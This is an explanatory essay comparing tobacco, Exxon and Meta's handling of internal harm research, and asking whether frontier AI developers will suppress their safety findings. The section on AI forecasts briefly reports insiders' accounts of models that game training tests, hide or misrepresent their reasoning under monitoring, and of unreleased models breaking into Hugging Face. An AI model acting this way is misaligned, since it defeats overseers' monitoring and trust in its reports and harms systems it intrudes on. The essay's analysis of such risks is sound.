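# Does the tobacco and oil record predict how AI developers treat their own safety research?

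## The tobacco record and what it is said to predict about AI developers

Companies often study the harm that their products do or may do, and must then choose whether to publish the findings or keep them from the people at risk. Cigarette makers kept theirs from smokers for about half a century, and lawsuits have since exposed their conduct in more detail than that of almost any other industry. People usually cite oil companies, especially Exxon, as the next example.

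Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now also employ researchers to study what could go wrong with their products. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some critics expect these companies to treat that research as the cigarette makers treated theirs. Whether the critics are right depends on why the cigarette makers acted as they did and how similar an AI developer's position is.

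### The cigarette makers from 1953 to 2006

By 1953 studies linking smoking to lung cancer had reached the popular press, and the industry feared for its sales. That December the presidents of five companies (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco) met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to work out a common reply. They hired a public relations firm together, according to *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in the government's later case against them. They also agreed not to seek customers by suggesting that their own cigarettes were less risky than a rival's. The pact removed the main commercial reason any of them might have had to talk about the danger.

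The firm was Hill & Knowlton. In *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, the historian Allan Brandt recounts that its founder, John Hill, wanted the industry to take control of the science. Hill thought it shortsighted to attack researchers personally or simply to assure smokers that cigarettes were safe. He had his staff look for scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer, especially those with another explanation for the disease.

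On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement. It ran in 448 newspapers and reached about 43 million Americans, according to *Failed promises of the cigarette industry and its effect on consumer misperceptions* (2002). The signatories declared their products harmless, called their customers' health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for independent research. A trial court later found that they had already documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke by then. The Department of Justice quotes the court's opinion at length in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, its 2010 brief to the Supreme Court.

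The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to keep their promise of research, and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. By 1986 the council could claim more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 published papers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compare tobacco's research funding with that of large technology companies in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They write that the council's figures were accurate, but that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.

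In the summer of 1963 the tobacco industry was waiting for a report on smoking from the Surgeon General, the US government's senior public health official. On 17 July Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote an internal memo on how to respond to it. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* reproduces long extracts. Yeaman wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug. He was more guarded about cancer. He listed it among the charges he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would bring, though he thought the odds were "greatly against" proving that smoke played no part in it.

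Besides his better-known admission, Yeaman advised the companies to finance serious research into the causes of lung cancer and suggested that they voluntarily put a warning on the packet. He reasoned that a warning would help them argue in court that smokers had knowingly accepted the risk. So in 1963 at least one tobacco lawyer thought the threat of lawsuits was a reason to tell smokers more. The companies did not print a warning until Congress required one.

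Outsiders know of the memo because Merrell Williams, who had worked for one of Brown & Williamson's law firms, took copies of it and other papers. The documents reached Congress, and an anonymous sender passed them to a tobacco researcher at the University of California. They then appeared on the internet. Far more came out through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Minnesota's lawyers gathered more than 33 million pages this way, and a judge opened them to the public in March 1998 (Los Angeles Times, *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data*, 1998). Minnesota's settlement and a national one later that year brought the total to roughly 70 million pages, according to *Open doorway to truth*, a study of the trial's legacy.

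The national settlement, called the Master Settlement Agreement, resolved the claims of 46 states. The Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* traces it to a broader June 1997 settlement that led to a bill in Congress. When the bill failed, the states negotiated a new agreement, which left out both federal power to regulate cigarettes and penalties of up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall far enough. It did dissolve three of the industry's research and publicity bodies, including the Council for Tobacco Research.

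In 1999 the federal government sued the tobacco companies under a law against racketeering. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. On 17 August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to defraud smokers. She found that they had lied about disease, addiction, secondhand smoke, their control of nicotine levels and their marketing to young people. She also found that they had falsely presented "light" cigarettes as less harmful and had suppressed research to keep the truth from the public. She ordered them to publish corrections and barred them from rebuilding the research bodies. The government did not prove one charge, that the companies had deliberately held back designs for a less hazardous cigarette.

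The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the judgment in 2009. The Department of Justice noted in its brief that the companies' lawyer had told the appeals judges the companies were not challenging any of the findings of fact, though without agreeing with them. The tobacco record is therefore an unusually firm standard for judging other industries, since many such lawsuits end in a payment and no findings.

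### Four forms of suppression

Suppression means keeping a hazard finding from the public, stopping the study that would produce it, or disputing it in public while accepting it in private. The cigarette makers did all three and also paid for research that drew attention away from the hazard. An outsider would need different evidence to detect each practice.

Nicotine is the clearest case of hiding a finding. Staff at Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, studied the drug's effects from 1962 to 1984, and in the early years company officials wrote openly about addiction, according to *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995). The committee behind the 1964 Surgeon General's report had asked the industry for all the relevant information it had. The companies did not share what they knew about nicotine, and the report barely mentioned the subject,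 according to a University of Pittsburgh lecture on the episode. No Surgeon General issued a full report on nicotine addiction until 1988. Companies can also hide findings by destroying evidence. Before the federal trial, Judge Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven of its executives and officers had violated her order to preserve documents, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

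A company can also avoid a finding by not doing the study. Drawing on earlier work on the industry's papers, Abdalla and Abdalla report that the people who decided on the Council for Tobacco Research's grants, usually lawyers, refused any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. The companies' internal documents show that they feared their own research on secondhand smoke would turn out badly for them. Kessler's findings, as quoted in *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009), include the termination of research already under way. A cancelled project leaves evidence behind, such as a contract or an angry scientist, but a study that nobody proposes leaves no such evidence. Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that would serve the public but that those able to carry it out have no interest in doing.

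Distraction research is sound research that a sponsor pays for because it draws attention to causes or risks other than the sponsor's product. The tobacco industry funded work on whether keeping pet birds raises the risk of lung disease. Where it could not shift the blame so directly, it funded basic cancer research that left out tobacco. Some of this research was good and useful, so an outsider can learn little from its quality about why the sponsor chose it. Distraction research fits the definition of suppression less well than the other practices do, because every result may be true and public. It belongs with them because it served the same purpose in the tobacco case.

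The companies' most visible tactic was to dispute published evidence that they accepted in private. For more than forty years they called the link between smoking and disease an open question, and they attacked the Surgeon General's reports. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the doubt was meant to give smokers "a psychological crutch" for carrying on. In 1994 the heads of the big companies, including Brown & Williamson's, told a congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* prints their testimony beside Yeaman's memo from three decades earlier. The cigarette makers were at fault because they contradicted their own files, not because they disagreed with published science, and outsiders could not see the contradiction until the files came out.

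### Safety research at an AI developer

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their "safety research" covers several different activities. One is alignment research, which is work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers might give a model a task it could cheat on and check whether it does, or look inside the model's computations for signs that it is misleading its users.

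Other staff test models for dangerous abilities before release. For instance, they check whether a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into computer networks by itself. They may give the model exam questions or practical tasks, or test whether a group of novices using it outperforms a group without it.

Developers also study their users. They can use their records of millions of conversations to estimate how many people turn to a chatbot when they are distressed or come to depend on it. They can also run controlled trials, assigning people to use a chatbot in different ways and comparing how they fare. Some researchers study effects on society, such as how AI affects jobs or the spread of false information.

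AI developers' studies of their users most resemble the cigarette makers' research, because they concern harm that may already be happening to customers. Much alignment research and most testing for dangerous abilities deals with harms that researchers forecast but that have not yet occurred. Anyone drawing a lesson from tobacco therefore needs to specify which research it applies to, since a developer might be candid about the risk of biological weapons and secretive about harm to lonely teenagers, or the reverse.

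Much of this work reaches the public through two kinds of document. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy on what precautions to take for different dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. In outline, the developer names an ability that would be dangerous, sets a threshold for it, tests each new model against the threshold, and commits to stronger security or a delayed release if the model crosses it. The system card then reports the test results.

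The developer writes both documents and runs or commissions most of the tests, so it could repeat each of the tobacco practices. It could leave a bad result out of the system card, or decline to run a test it expected to go badly. It could fund work on a distant danger while a present one goes unstudied. It could also dispute an outside study whose conclusion its own staff had already reached.

### The inference from tobacco to AI

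Spelled out, the argument that AI developers will repeat the tobacco record runs roughly as follows.

1. Cigarette makers learned that their product harmed people, and they suppressed the findings for decades.
2. They did so because candour threatened their sales and exposed them to lawsuits and regulation.
3. AI developers control much of the research on their own products, depend on selling those products, and face lawsuits and regulation as well.
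4. Companies under similar pressures treat similar findings in similar ways.
5. AI developers will therefore tend to suppress what they learn about the harm their products do.

The court record settles the first premise and strongly supports the second, since Kessler named fear of litigation and of regulation among the companies' motives. The fourth premise is much weaker, because one industry cannot establish a rule about all industries, and even tobacco had an exception. Liggett, a small maker of discount cigarettes, broke with the other companies, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and helped the government's lawyers. It did so very late, but it had been under the same pressures as the others.

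Abdalla and Abdalla made an early academic version of the comparison, narrower than the one above and focused on corporate money in universities. They observe that tobacco companies began to fund research when public opinion turned against them and they faced the threat of legislation, and that technology companies began to fund work on AI ethics under similar conditions in the late 2010s. According to them, tobacco companies used the money to improve the industry's image, influence universities, shape the questions scientists asked, and find academics who would speak up for the industry. They then look for signs of each in the conduct of fourteen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

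The paper's main evidence is a survey of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be traced, 19 of 33 (58 percent) had received awards or grants directly from one of the companies. Including student funding and past employment raises the figure to 32 of 33. The survey does not establish that the companies singled out potential critics, because the rate of direct funding was also 58 percent among all the AI professors surveyed (48 of 83). The paper warns that the companies' general interest in AI may account for much of the pattern.

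Their evidence also includes a 2020 Reuters report that bears more closely on how companies treat research by their own staff. It described internal Google documents in which the company's scientists were told to "strike a positive tone", and a rule that they consult policy and public relations teams before taking up certain topics. This resembles the lawyers' control over tobacco research, though asking for a positive tone is much less serious than burying a result.

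Abdalla and Abdalla call the comparison imperfect. They grant that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and note that the harm done by an algorithm is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. They chose tobacco partly for its emotional force, because academics who first heard the argument had trouble believing that funding could sway them. They do not accuse technology companies of intending to distort research. They argue that industry money distorts it whether or not anyone means it to, and that intentions are visible in the tobacco case only because litigation made the tobacco companies' files public.

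That last point makes the prediction hard to test. In 1970 an observer who saw only the cigarette makers' public statements and published grants would have found a good deal of research and little proof of deceit. The lack of a comparable scandal at AI developers is likewise weak evidence that they are behaving well, since most are young companies whose files have only begun to reach the courts. But it can't count as evidence that they are behaving badly either, or nothing they did could count against the argument. The better test is to look at what a company did on particular occasions when it had an unwelcome finding, or could have had one.

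Skeptics of the prediction argue that the industries differ in four ways. AI developers say publicly that their technology is dangerous, whereas cigarette makers denied that theirs was. Safety findings can help sell an AI model because customers want one that is reliable and hard to misuse. Many of the harms at issue are still in the future, as the warming Exxon forecast once was, so there may be no established injury to conceal. The law also now requires some developers to disclose certain risks and protects employees who report them.

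Those who accept the comparison claim that AI developers resemble tobacco companies in three ways. First, developers are under pressure to bring in revenue, which an unwelcome finding could reduce by delaying a product or driving users away. Second, they are exposed to lawsuits in which an internal study could prove that the company knew of a danger. Third, they publish some hazard findings and withhold others according to their own interest.

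## Exxon's climate forecasts and hazards that lie in the future

Exxon's scientists were warning managers about global warming by 1977, nearly two decades before climate scientists announced that they could detect a human influence on the climate. The company was studying a harm that researchers had forecast but that had not yet occurred. Its record is therefore a test of the argument, made by skeptics of the tobacco comparison, that a company has no injuries to conceal while the harm still lies in the future.

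### What Exxon's scientists forecast

In 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. His graphs included a forecast that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. According to an internal study two years later, the most widely held theory was that the trend in fossil fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". Exxon's research arm ran three large projects on the subject from about 1979 to 1982. It ended them amid budget cuts, but its scientists kept building climate models with academic partners.

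In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, published in *Science* in January 2023, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tried to grade the company's forecasts. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for projections of temperature over time that also gave the carbon dioxide levels behind them. They found 16 projections, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind twelve of the projections, usually with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

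The three researchers compared each projection with the temperatures observed from its publication up to 2019, or up to its last year if that came sooner. They first compared degrees of warming per decade. But a forecaster can get the physics right and still miss on this measure, because people burn more or less fuel than the forecaster assumed. So they also compared warming relative to radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. They divided the change in temperature by the change in forcing and multiplied by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On either measure, they called a projection accurate if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observation included zero.

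Ten of the 16 projections were accurate on the simple measure and 12 on the adjusted one. Some documents gave separate high, middle and low cases for carbon dioxide, and counting each graph or table only once gives 10 of 12 and 9 of 12. The share that proved accurate was therefore between 63 and 83 percent, depending on the method. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, compared with an average of 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections from roughly the same period.

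Vague forecasts pass this test more easily than precise ones because their error bars are wider. The researchers therefore also calculated a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67 percent and the outside ones 69. The company's earliest, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored only 22. A projection that Exxon circulated to its managers in 1982, in a briefing marked as proprietary, scored 82 percent but narrowly failed the accuracy test.

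Exxon's scientists also estimated when the warming would stand out from natural variation. Across eleven documents from 1979 to 1985, the median estimate was 2000, plus or minus five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect on the climate.

Exxon foresaw the hazard about as clearly as university and government scientists did. Its scientists also published much of what they knew, whereas cigarette makers kept their nicotine research secret.

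### What newspaper readers were told

Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999, gave the public a different account. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) sorts 187 of the companies' documents by how easily the public could access them. There were 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and conference papers, and 36 "advertorials", which are paid advertisements written like opinion pieces. The advertorials ran in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004.

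The two researchers coded each document as acknowledging that global warming was real and caused by humans, doubting it, doing both, or taking no position. Among documents that took a position, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged it. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, and 81 percent expressed doubt. In a 1997 advertorial, Mobil told readers that the science was too uncertain to justify a plan that "could plunge economies into turmoil".

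The audiences also differed in size. The median peer-reviewed paper had 21 citations, and Supran and Oreskes infer from this that it had tens to hundreds of readers. The advertorials had millions of readers, and each cost about $31,000 in 2016 money.

Top executives also took this line. Supran and colleagues recount that in 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His company's scientists had by then been building such models for well over a decade.

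Supran and Oreskes conclude that the company misled the public about climate science but did not "suppress" it, a word they use narrowly to mean hiding research. On their evidence, Exxon and Mobil disputed in public what their own staff accepted in private, which was also the most visible thing the cigarette makers had done.

### ExxonMobil's answer and the dispute over method

ExxonMobil vice president Ken Cohen answered the first press reports in October 2015, saying that the company had supported climate research openly for nearly 40 years and that activists had "cherry-picked" remarks by employees. He said other statements showed that the company's researchers knew the science was still developing. ExxonMobil also pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed publications.

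ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) describes the accusation as a coordinated campaign by activist groups, with money from Rockefeller family charities. It notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, dropped an investigation in 2018 after reviewing more than 4.2 million company documents. It also cites the company's victory in a 2019 New York trial, where the state failed to prove that ExxonMobil had misled shareholders about the costs of climate change. The judge called it "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", according to Michigan Public's *Exxon climate predictions were accurate decades ago. Still it sowed doubt* (2023).

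Much of this answer is compatible with the research it is meant to rebut. Supran and Oreskes agree that the company published its science and that its scientists kept pace with their field. They object to the advertisements, and a list of journal articles doesn't address that objection.

ExxonMobil also hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the 2017 study. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* reports her objections. She thought the people coding the documents should not have known the research question, but the coders included the investigators themselves, and Oreskes had declared on Twitter in 2015 that Exxon had deliberately misled the public. She also objected that the sample treated Exxon and Mobil as one company in the years when they were still separate.

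Her point about the coders is fair. Supran and Oreskes both coded a random 36 documents and agreed on the overall position 89 percent of the time, but two people who share a view can also share a bias. Still, only a large bias could produce a gap between 80 percent and 12 percent, and they published the supporting quotations for every document, so a hostile reader could recode them. Neither side is disinterested. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study, and Supran and Oreskes have both given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies.

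The more important objection is that the private admissions may have been Exxon's and the public doubts Mobil's, in which case neither company necessarily contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, respond by citing a 1983 Mobil status report. In it, Mobil noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" about how severe the effects would be, but also warned that a doubling of carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C and that governments might restrict fossil fuels. Better evidence comes from 1995, when Mobil helped write a climate science primer for an industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, that rejected current contrarian theories as unconvincing. Two years later, Mobil told newspaper readers that nobody knew what role man-made greenhouse gases might play.

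### What changes when the harm is still to come

The Exxon case shows that a company can have research to suppress long before anybody is hurt, because a forecast of harm can threaten its business. A company facing a future hazard does differ from a cigarette maker, but mostly in ways that make suppression easier.

Nobody in 1982 could sue Exxon over a flood that had not happened yet, so the company had less reason than the cigarette makers to fear that its own files would be used against it. Both oil companies worried about regulation instead. In a 1980 communications plan, Exxon's staff wrote that the research mattered because future public decisions "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion". Without lawsuits, there was also no legal discovery to make the companies' papers public. Journalists brought Exxon's memos to wide attention only in 2015, 38 years after Black's briefing. By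 January 2023, the company faced more than 20 climate suits from states and local governments.

For years there was also no measurement that could disprove a denial. The 1982 briefing told Exxon's managers that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet and that scientists were unlikely to detect any before 1995. In 1954, by contrast, anyone who doubted the cigarette makers could look at studies of people with lung cancer. Data had arrived by the time of the IPCC's announcement in 1995, but in 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change.

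Forecasts are uncertain, so honest doubt about them is hard to tell from manufactured doubt. Supran and Oreskes faced this problem in their 2017 study because most of the internal documents date from before 1990, when a careful scientist could reasonably doubt that warming had begun. They therefore excused doubts about whether warming was real in documents up to 1990, and doubts about whether humans caused it in documents up to 1995. Without that allowance, 17 percent of the internal documents plainly acknowledge human-caused warming, 61 percent mix acknowledgement with doubt, and 22 percent express only doubt. The 80 percent figure thus depends heavily on a judgement about what was reasonable at the time, though the results for the other kinds of document don't depend heavily on it.

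One way around the problem is to compare the uncertainty a company reports to its managers with the uncertainty it claims in public. According to Supran and colleagues, the error margin on Exxon's projections was about 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for those of independent academics. That range excluded zero human-caused warming, and Exxon's scientists never suggested that zero was possible. Raymond nevertheless wrote in 2000 that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. Such a gap is much better evidence of manufactured doubt than a public claim of uncertainty alone.

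A distant hazard also helps a company that wants to delay, because the company only has to keep the argument going, not win it. Mobil's 1983 report said some scientists thought planning needed to start soon because any remedy would take so long. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so every year of argument made the eventual problem larger.

Exxon and Mobil's public doubts about global warming grew as regulation approached, even though the evidence for warming was getting stronger. Exxon's scientists were publishing on the subject in the early 1980s, when limits on fossil fuels were a remote possibility. In 1988, the advice in an internal memo was to "emphasize the uncertainty", and the first climate advertorial followed in 1989. In 1997, when governments were negotiating the Kyoto treaty to cut emissions, nine advertorials cast doubt on the science. If AI developers behave the same way, their current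 openness about future dangers is only weak evidence of how they will behave once a finding could lead to a binding limit on their business.

### How AI forecasts differ from Exxon's

Researchers could grade Exxon's forecasts because climate scientists shared a physical model. They could calculate how much heat a given rise in carbon dioxide would trap, and outsiders who did so got nearly the same answer as Exxon. There is no agreed formula for turning an AI model's size, training or test results into a probability of serious harm, so a developer's forecast rests much more on judgement. This makes it harder to tell whether an AI developer's public statements contradict its internal forecasts, as Exxon's did, because there may be no graph in a memo to compare them with. It also makes honest disagreement more likely, and an executive who plays down a risk can usually find a respected expert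 who sincerely agrees.

The developers' own staff are also divided. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that game the tests used to train them and sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning when researchers monitor them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others aren't convinced and want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

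OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may hold back even when that is costly. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

The report is good evidence that staff at both companies are worried and divided, but much weaker evidence of suppression. The sources are unnamed, and Mills does not say how many employees hold each view. More importantly, neither company is publicly denying what its staff fear. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead as saying in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Leaders at both companies have also publicly warned of dangers as grave as human extinction, whereas Raymond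 never said anything comparable about oil.

But AI developers have an advantage that Exxon lacked, because outsiders have no way to check how bad the problem is. Anyone can measure the atmosphere, and Exxon built most of its models with academics who were free to publish. If Exxon had kept all its research secret, the world would still have learned about global warming at about the same time. An unreleased AI model runs on its developer's own computers, and outsiders can study it only if the developer lets them. A developer can therefore know things about a hazard that nobody else knows. In that respect, it is more like the cigarette makers with their nicotine research than like Exxon.

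That advantage could grow. Mills reports a debate inside both companies about whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them. Withholding a dangerous model may well be right. However, developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so an unreleased model might never get one. Outsiders would then depend on what the developer volunteered or what the law required it to report.

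AI developers may have less time than Exxon did, though. Exxon's forecasts took about two decades to become testable. Unreleased AI models have already broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If a developer publicly dismissed its staff's warnings, an incident could prove the warnings right within months.

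## Meta's research on its users, from halted study to settlement

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the closest precedent for the AI developers. It is a software company that hired scientists to study how its products affected people, and it now develops AI as well. Its scientists used records that only the company held to study harm that might already be happening to customers, as an AI developer does when it studies its chatbot's users. Exxon's scientists, by contrast, forecast a harm that anyone could later measure in the atmosphere.

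### The researchers and the 2021 leak

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, began hiring social scientists more than a decade ago, according to a March 2026 CNBC article by Jonathan Vanian, quoted in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Currier, 2026). Vanian writes that Facebook and similar companies could show, by hiring them, that they took the possible risks of their products seriously.

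In 2021 a former Meta employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper reported that the company knew Instagram could damage teenagers' mental health and body image, especially among girls. A group of state attorneys general then opened an investigation, according to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

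Vanian says Meta began clamping down on its research teams after Haugen became a prominent whistleblower. One senior Meta data analyst still defends secrecy. He testified in Tennessee in August 2026 that the leak had shown him people would misinterpret and misrepresent user research if Meta released it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. He may be right that outsiders misread internal slides, but his experience could equally support publishing more, because a full published study, with its methods and caveats, is harder to misread.

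### Project Mercury

Meta had already stopped at least one unwelcome study before the leak, according to lawyers for US school districts suing the company. Their November 2025 brief describes Project Mercury, a study of how Meta's apps affected well-being, political polarization, news reading and everyday social contact. The project began in late 2019, according to Firstpost.

Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a deactivation study, in which people stop using a service for a while and report how they feel. Those who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and less comparing of themselves with others. The court brief takes this result from Meta's own documents. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the brief's allegation that Meta then called off further work, published nothing,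 and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.

Some staff disagreed. One researcher allegedly wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee asked whether, if the results were bad and Meta withheld them but they leaked, people would compare Meta to the cigarette makers, who knew that "cigs were bad" and kept "that info to themselves". LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) gives the question in this conditional form, so the employee may have asked it before Meta decided what to do. The question shows that someone at Meta saw the parallel and worried about appearances, but it isn't evidence of how much harm Facebook did.

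Meta spokesman Andy Stone answered that the study was a failed pilot. Participants in a deactivation study know they have left Facebook, so those who believe it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. Stone said Meta had planned the study in stages to overcome these expectation effects, and ended it when the pilot failed to do so. In his view, the result provided no evidence about the actual effect of using the platform.

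This objection is serious, and Meta seems to have raised much the same one at the time in its remark about the "media narrative", which the plaintiffs treat as an excuse. People who had read for years that Facebook was harmful would expect to feel better without it. The objection is less convincing as a reason not to publish. Stone himself said that public deactivation studies had found the same effect, so other researchers had thought such results worth publishing despite the problem. Meta could also have tried another study design.

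If the plaintiffs are right, Meta suppressed Mercury both by withholding a finding and by ending the work that might have confirmed it. If Stone is right, the company dropped a failed pilot and withheld a result it thought meaningless. Outsiders could not easily tell which account was right when the brief appeared, because the underlying documents were not public. Meta had asked the court to strike them, though Stone said it objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

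The plaintiffs also allege that Meta lied when it told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury does not clearly contradict that statement, because it studied the effects of a week away from Facebook, not the effects of Instagram on teenage girls. However, a company that stops trying to measure a harm can later say truthfully that it has no measurement of it.

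### The part played by Meta's lawyers

Later evidence suggests that Meta's lawyers had a good deal of control over what its researchers could study and write. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's exchanges with its lawyers confidential, did not protect certain Meta documents, because of an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* quotes her finding that the lawyers advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, specifically to limit Meta's potential liability. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said the District's claims about the research were misleading.

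Williams needed only probable cause to apply the exception, much less than proof of fraud. Business groups asked the District's appeals court to overturn her ruling. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) cites a guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell", so Meta is not alone in worrying about what employees put in writing. The appeals court declined to intervene in July 2026, finding no "clear and indisputable error" by Williams (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). That narrow ground leaves open whether she was right.

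Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, have made a more serious charge. According to a summary of their testimony and related documents in After Babel, lawyers embedded in research teams demanded the destruction of findings they considered too sensitive. After Babel is the newsletter of Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who argues that social media harms teenagers' mental health, so it takes a side in the dispute.

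More documents became public in October 2026 in the federal case that the school districts had joined. They show that Meta rebuffed its own employees' efforts to study the effects of social media on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor (2026), in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, writes that Meta's lawyers stopped the studies. Frustrated researchers asked whether the legal department would approve a study limited to social support and other positive outcomes.

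This closely resembles how tobacco lawyers turned down grant proposals that acknowledged the danger of smoking. It is also unusually direct evidence of undone science, because employees proposed the studies and complained in writing when they couldn't do them. But O'Connor is a committed critic who argued before the release that technology companies were copying the tobacco industry, and the full correspondence may make the lawyers' reasons look more defensible.

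The same documents describe plans to influence outside research. O'Connor reports that Meta wanted credit for proposing a National Academies of Sciences study of social media and young people's mental health, and hoped to shape the study's questions. It also aimed to turn academics against Haidt, though there is less evidence that it carried out this plan. *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) quotes two academics drawn into the controversy. Candice Odgers says Meta never approached her to shape her public statements, and Andrew Gelman says it never contacted him about Haidt. Heer worries that the plan will now discredit honest criticism of Haidt's research, some of which may be warranted.

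### The 2026 verdicts and the settlement

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram and exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million from the two companies combined, half of it in punitive damages.

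The Los Angeles jurors also accepted a claim of failure to warn, which generally means that a maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users. They found by ten votes to two that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and had not warned of the risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). Meta replied that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app.

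The Los Angeles verdict is not final. The trial judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta also promised to appeal in New Mexico. On 6 August a judge there ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay a further $567 million to remedy the harm. That brought the total to $942 million, according to Gil (2026) in *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*.

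By far the largest sum was the roughly $17 billion that Meta agreed to pay to settle the claims of 47 states. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, accusing it of deliberately designing addictive features and hiding them from the public. A trial of the first four states' claims opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026, and Meta agreed to settle in its second week, on 26 August. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement with the 29 states in her court the same day, though she raised concerns about Meta's handling of attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

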